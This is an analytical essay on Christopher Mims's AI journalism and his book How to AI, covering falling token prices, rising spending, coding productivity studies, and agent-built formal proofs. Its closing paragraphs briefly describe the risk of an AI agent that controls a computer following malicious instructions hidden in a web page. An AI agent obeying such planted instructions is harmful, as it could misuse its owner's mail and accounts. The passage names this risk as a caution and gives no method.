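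On the Journal's podcast, in *Why One AI Godfather Says AI Is Dumber Than a Cat* (2024), Mims discussed why LeCun, unlike other leaders in the field, saw no existential peril in today's AI. One of LeCun's reasons was that the models were not smart enough to be a threat, which becomes less convincing as they improve. His other reason, if true, would still hold for more capable models. He thinks researchers can design intelligent machines that remain "steerable and safe", a phrase from the title of his lecture, and the puzzle results have no bearing on whether they can.

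### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

Mims's claims about the economics of AI were better supported. In August 2025 he wrote that AI was getting more expensive to use even though the price per token was falling. A token is a word or piece of a word, and AI companies charge business customers by the number of tokens a model reads and writes.

This is because newer uses of AI consume far more tokens. *AI's Hidden Price Tag Threatens Indie Developers and Startups* (Liz Ticong, 2025) reproduces the Journal's figures. The last column of this table shows each task's cost at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens.

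| Task | Tokens | Cost at $1 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chatbot question | 50 to 500 | up to 0.05 cents |
| Summary of a short document | 200 to 6,000 | up to 0.6 cents |
| Basic help with code | 500 to 2,000 | up to 0.2 cents |
| Writing complex code | 20,000 to 100,000 or more | 2 to 10 cents or more |
| Analysis of a legal document | 75,000 to 250,000 or more | 7.5 to 25 cents or more |
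| Multi-step work by an AI agent | 100,000 to 1 million or more | 10 cents to $1 or more |

Suppose a company pays $10 per million tokens and asks a chatbot questions that take 500 tokens each, so each question costs half a cent. The price then falls by 90%, to $1 per million, and the company starts giving an AI agent jobs that take 500,000 tokens each. Each job costs 50 cents, a hundred times as much as a question did, because it uses a thousand times as many tokens.

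Ivan Zhao, the chief executive of the software company Notion, told the Journal that AI had cut Notion's margins by about 10%. Ticong adds that users of Cursor, a coding tool, used up a month's credits in days after Cursor changed its pricing, and that Replit's customers complained when it began charging more for complex tasks.

Mims identified a problem for companies that had promised customers unlimited use at a fixed price. AI had not necessarily become worse value, since an agent that does an hour of somebody's work for 50 cents is a bargain, and the half-cent answer may have been useless.

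His account of spending has held up. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, called this an example of the Jevons paradox. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power made engines worth using for many more jobs.

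Model makers have tried to limit rising token counts. According to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost 67% more per token than the company's smaller Sonnet model but needed 76% fewer tokens to get the same result, so a job that cost $1 on Sonnet cost 40 cents on Opus. If Slok is right, companies will respond to lower costs by giving the models more jobs to do.

Around the start of November 2025, Mims described another way to save money. He compared the AI systems inside companies to a factory with a conveyor belt, according to TMCnet's *Small Language Models, Real Enterprise Work*. Ordinary software carries data between stations, and a small model at each station repeats one focused job. A large model may draw up the plan at the start. The arrangement makes technical sense because a small model needs less computation per token, and in many business uses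 a model performs "a small number of specialized tasks repetitively and with little variation", in the words of a research paper quoted in Language Log's *Little Models, Language and otherwise*.

The savings can be large. If a big model costs $10 per million tokens and a small one costs 50 cents, a company that sends a tenth of a million tokens to the big model and the rest to the small one pays $1.45 instead of $10.

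Companies do seem to be moving this way. Fortune (2026) reported in September on data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the most advanced models' share of American businesses' AI usage had fallen from about 53% in early August to 45%. The average price businesses paid had dropped from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents. One month is a short time to judge usage by, but the figures fit the column well and give some support to Mims's 2024 worry that AI would become a commodity.

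Mims was much too pessimistic about revenue, though. According to figures Todd cites, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had reached $100 billion by July. They also spend enormous sums, so whether the investment will pay off is still unclear. But the revenue shows that customers found far more uses for AI than Mims expected when he wrote that there seemed to be fewer applications than people had imagined.

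### Writing code and shipping it

It is much less clear whether those customers are getting their money's worth. Programming offers useful evidence because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Mert Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who began using an AI tool with similar ones who had not, and compared the two groups afterwards.

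The tools increased the number of commits, or saved batches of code changes. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines, raised it by 40%. The total effect was 140% with coding agents that work in conversation with the developer and 180% with agents that work on their own. But the developers started only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, MIT Sloan reported. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total usage.

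They attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, since somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and release it. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimated a low elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort.

A standard formula shows how much that matters. If A is the work AI does and H is the work people do, and the two count equally, an elasticity of 0.25 gives an output of Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). When A and H are both 1, output is also 1. Raising A by 180%, to 2.8, without changing H raises output by only 24%. Even if A became infinite, output would rise by only 26%, because people would still be doing the same amount of work. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is not far from the 30% increase in releases.

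This is the best evidence for Mims's view that people, more than inventions, set the pace of technological change, though the mechanism differs slightly from the one he described. In 2024 he expected habits to keep workers from adopting AI. The developers in this study were already using it heavily, and the delay came later, in the parts of the job that AI was not doing. If agents learn to do those parts too, the bottleneck could ease much faster than habits usually change.

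Other businesses report similar results. The consulting firm Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found that AI had saved them much less than they had projected, although most planned to spend more. Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) quotes Bain's conclusion: "The technology worked. The value didn't arrive." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that doubts about whether companies will earn back what they spend on AI were "the most fair criticism" at present. Axios noted that these complaints come from early adopters and that most of the economy has barely started using AI. Todd, though enthusiastic about the technology, had not expected large effects on economic growth or employment by October 2026, and he found none.

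## The podcast, the AI handbook and the column, 2024 to 2026

Mims went on a Journal podcast in 2024 to discuss his column about LeCun. From 2025 he and his fellow columnist Tim Higgins hosted The Wall Street Journal's *Bold Names*, a weekly show of roughly half-hour interviews with business leaders. The Journal released 36 episodes in the first year. Most guests were executives, from companies including IBM, Visa and McLaren Racing, but former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice also appeared and discussed the technology race with China.

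In two consecutive episodes in October 2025, the hosts asked guests with a large stake in AI whether it would work out for them. The first was Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, who had been at Google for more than two decades. They asked her whether search could survive chatbots that answer questions directly. She replied that the company had weathered disruption before and that AI would expand how people explore the web rather than erode it, according to The Wall Street Journal's episode notes. Even if she is right about Google, other websites could suffer, because a person who reads an AI answer at the top of the results page may ask more questions and visit fewer pages.

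The next guest was Martin Casado, who leads the $1.25 billion infrastructure practice at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Morgan Stanley expected investment in chips, servers and data centers to reach nearly $3 trillion by 2028, and technology companies were borrowing heavily to pay for it. Mims and Higgins asked whether the investment would earn a return. Casado was optimistic and compared the boom with the building of the internet in the 1990s.

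That comparison is not very comforting, because many of the companies that laid fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s went bankrupt. They were right that people would want to send vast amounts of data, but their debts came due before the demand arrived. Mims had said something similar in 2024, when he wrote that bubbles can be useful even if they are wasteful. Casado also invests in AI for a living, so he was another of Mims's sources with a stake in what he was describing, although an interview gives the hosts a chance to challenge him.

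Mims's last new interview for the show came out on January 23, 2026, when he and Higgins talked to the founder of a non-alcoholic beer company. The notes for new episodes from January 30 to April 3 list Higgins but not Mims, who appears only in a February rerun. The latest episode, with the chief executive of McDonald's, came out on April 10. In November, The Wall Street Journal's entry in a podcast directory showed no newer episodes but still listed both men as hosts, so it is unclear whether Mims had given up the role.

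The Journal's technology desk was changing too. In 2025 Emma Tucker, the editor in chief, fired its longtime editor, Jason Dean, and laid off about a dozen others in the bureau, according to Oliver Darcy of the media newsletter Status (quoted in Roush, 2026, *Behind the tech coverage overhaul at the WSJ*). Several more reporters left in 2026. Joanna Stern, the personal technology columnist since the end of 2013, left in February to build her own media company, though she planned to keep contributing (Roush, 2026, *WSJ personal tech columnist Stern is departing*). Mims was still the paper's technology columnist on March 24, when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted him under that title on his blog.

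### Merely software

Crown Currency, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published Mims's book *How to AI* on January 27, 2026, and Hachette released the British edition the same day. The book is for people who feel they should be using AI at work and don't know where to begin, and for enthusiasts who can't get their colleagues interested. In *The guide to AI for the rest of us*, a post in the newsletter he started to accompany the book, Mims wrote that it also covers "what we should not be using it for".

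Mims organized the book around 24 "laws" of AI, which he said he had worked out over more than a decade of reporting. They are rules of thumb. One, "Give AI your least favorite things to do," is advice, and others describe what the technology can and cannot do.

The premise of Penguin Random House's *How to AI* is that AI is "nothing to be afraid of" because it is "merely software". This is sensible reassurance for a nervous office worker, since people learn software by trying it out and seeing what breaks, but it is a poor argument about danger. Software runs hospital equipment and power grids, and how much anyone should fear a program depends on what it can do and what it has access to.

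Mims preferred to call AI "simulated intelligence" to remind readers how alien it is compared with people, pets and "even the things that creep and crawl on this earth". The phrase continues the argument of his 2021 column that artificial intelligence is not intelligent, and shares its weakness, because a simulated calculation still produces a real answer.

The term does encourage good habits, though. A book review in LLRX, an online journal of legal research and technology, pointed out in April 2026 that lawyers who think of AI this way will treat its writing as a draft and check it. The reviewer especially liked Mims's explanation of hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, and took from the book that the fluency of these statements is a bigger problem than the fact that AI makes things up.

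### An assistant, not a replacement

Mims stated the first law most bluntly in his newsletter on January 10, 2026. He wrote that AI is "not going to take your job" and might make you "marginally more productive", which he considered a surprisingly big deal for the economy. He has a point, because if AI added half a percentage point a year to the growth of output per worker, each worker would produce about 10% more after 20 years than without it. The publisher promised readers more, including job security and a higher income.

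According to LLRX, Mims reasons that AI is fast and sometimes insightful but prone to error, so a person has to ask the right questions and then judge the answers. The first chapter profiles Kim Jones Pennepaker, a Dallas personal injury lawyer whose methods the reviewer recommended to lawyers who want to use AI without being embarrassed by its fabrications. Other examples include a small contractor whose software automates construction bids that used to take hundreds of hours. Mims told the podcaster Justin Brady that this kind of work is "toil", meaning work people don't want to do.

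These are good examples of AI helping people who already have jobs, but they are less informative about people looking for one. According to Brady, in *How to Ai with Christopher Mims*, Mims also described sales teams that used AI to close more deals without adding staff. If ten salespeople who used to close 100 deals a year now close 130, nobody has lost a job. But a company that wanted 130 deals would once have hired three more people, and the existing staff won't notice that AI has replaced those hires.

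Mims acknowledged some of this, telling Brady that AI may disrupt entry-level hiring and that some film jobs, such as concept art, are disappearing. In an interview for a technology podcast, Metis Strategy's *How to AI*, he argued that experts benefit most from AI. That is plausible, but it makes the entry-level problem worse. Junior lawyers become experts partly by doing the toil, and a firm that gives all of it to a machine will need another way to train them.

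The best evidence for the law in 2026 came from Google DeepMind, which had good reason to hope the law was false. The company reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The lab had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

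However, "steer or contribute" covers both an engineer who writes half the code and one who types a single sentence of correction. The other 12% or so of changes needed no human steering or contribution. The figure supports Mims's description of AI as an assistant at one of the world's most advanced AI companies, but it doesn't measure how much human work remained in each change, and it is compatible with fewer people doing that work.

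### Creativity

The second of the three main claims is that AI isn't creative but can help people be creative. Mims told Brady that AI is currently "not a good writer" and isn't capable of originality. But he thought filmmakers could use it to create ambitious scenes they couldn't otherwise afford, which might eventually help independents compete with studios. The book also describes how the marketing team at the bleach maker Clorox generates advertisements with AI.

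An uncreative tool could still help with advertisements. If a model writes 20 slogans and 19 are dull, a marketer can read them all in a few minutes and keep the good one. The quality of the average slogan hardly matters, because the marketer judges which ones are good. But the model still wrote the good slogan, so the distinction between being creative and helping someone else be creative is less clear than the law suggests.

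Todd Henry had Mims on his podcast the day *How to AI* came out, and took Ada Lovelace as his inspiration for the episode. In 1843, Lovelace argued that a mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed couldn't originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. Her argument fits a machine that follows explicit instructions, but it fits a language model badly, because developers train the model on examples and often can't predict its output.

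The law looks weakest in mathematics. By Benjamin Todd's account, AI had solved hundreds of open problems. At least some of them needed a new idea, and that idea often didn't come from a person. Mims can reasonably answer that he was writing for people with office jobs, and that finding a proof is different from writing a good novel. In that case, the law should be that AI is a mediocre writer, a narrower claim that a better model could overturn.

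### Prototypes and finished proofs

Mims's third claim is that AI "can't create finished products, but it's great at prototypes". The usual difficulty is checking the output. Say a lawyer takes 60 minutes to write a contract. AI drafts it almost instantly, but she needs 15 minutes to check the draft, and one draft in five is so bad that she has to write the contract herself. Her average time falls to 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes. If checking takes 50 minutes because she has to reread every case the draft cites, the average is 62 minutes, longer than writing the contract without AI.

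This also suggests why experts would gain the most, since they can usually spot mistakes faster. A beginner may take so long to check the draft that the tool saves no time, or may hand the draft in unchecked.

Two mathematical projects in 2026 removed most of that cost. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalog of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens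 of agents directed by its staff took 24 days, or about 625 pages a day.

In a computer-checked proof, a program verifies that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. People still have to check that the stated theorem is the one they meant to prove, but nobody has to read the thousands of steps behind it. Such proofs are finished products by a stricter standard than almost any office document has to meet. The agents' work on the classification also exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published human arguments.

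Neither project is strong evidence against Mims's law about creativity, because mathematicians had already proved both theorems and supplied the main ideas. People also directed the agents, so a defender of Mims could correctly say that AI was only assisting, though "assistant" is an odd word for a team that does nearly all of the writing while one person supervises. It is also hard to see what would contradict the third law if these proofs do not.

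Within a year of publication, Mims's advice to treat AI's output as a prototype no longer accurately described what AI could do. It is still good advice for most of his readers, because most office work has no equivalent of a proof checker.

Reviewers liked the book. Kirkus Reviews (2025) called it "a significant and pioneering survey" and enjoyed the jokes, including a remark by Mims, a former neuroscience technician, that "Neuroscience is a pretty shit way to try to understand the human mind". LLRX called it "a keeper". Its reviewer's one reservation was that books about AI age quickly, though he or she thought Mims's focus on basic principles would help this one last longer than most. That seems true of his advice to check AI's output, but not of his claims about what AI can't do. The publisher was more careful about those limits, describing AI as terrible at some things "at least right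 now".

The endorsements deserve more caution than the reviews because three came from the chief executives of Salesforce, Box and Docusign, which sell AI features to the kinds of businesses the book addresses. Melanie Mitchell's endorsement is more persuasive because she has written critically about AI's abilities. She praised the book as both optimistic and realistic.

### Control of the computer

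Mims had become more positive about AI since warning in 2024 that it was losing steam. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary, *How to AI* concludes that AI will affect nearly everything as much as the internet has, often without people realizing it. He had already accepted that AI could have large effects in the long run, but now he was telling readers how to benefit from them. His view on whether AI could work without people changed much less.

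He was also inconsistent about how urgent it was to start using AI. In a newsletter post of January 5, 2026, *You don't have to use AI - yet*, he rejected the marketing message that people who don't use it will fall hopelessly behind. But he told Brady that companies that don't embrace its productivity gains will probably lose out to those that do. Both can be true if individuals have more time than their employers, though employees of those companies might reasonably feel rushed.

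Mims told Brady that he uses AI to get away from the computer. He used to type notes during interviews, but software now transcribes them, so he can concentrate on the conversation and even take a walk while he talks. He predicted a return to an "oral culture" in which people talk to always-available AI assistants and spend less time looking at screens. The prediction extends his 2016 column on conversation-based systems.

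In the remark that Willison quoted in March 2026, Mims said that giving AI "total control of my computer and therefore my entire life" would look foolish in retrospect. He compared the people doing it to the television host Jimmy Fallon holding up a picture of his Bored Ape, one of a series of cartoon apes that collectors bought as digital tokens for large sums before prices collapsed.

The comparison is funny but not very apt. A Bored Ape was worth only what the next buyer would pay, whereas an AI agent can do useful work because it controls a computer, and that control also lets it do harm. The agent may be able to read its owner's mail, open files and act in any account where the owner is already logged in. It may also follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page. When Mims published his Twitter password in 2014, strangers still needed a code from his phone to get in, but an agent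 may never need one if its owner has already logged in.
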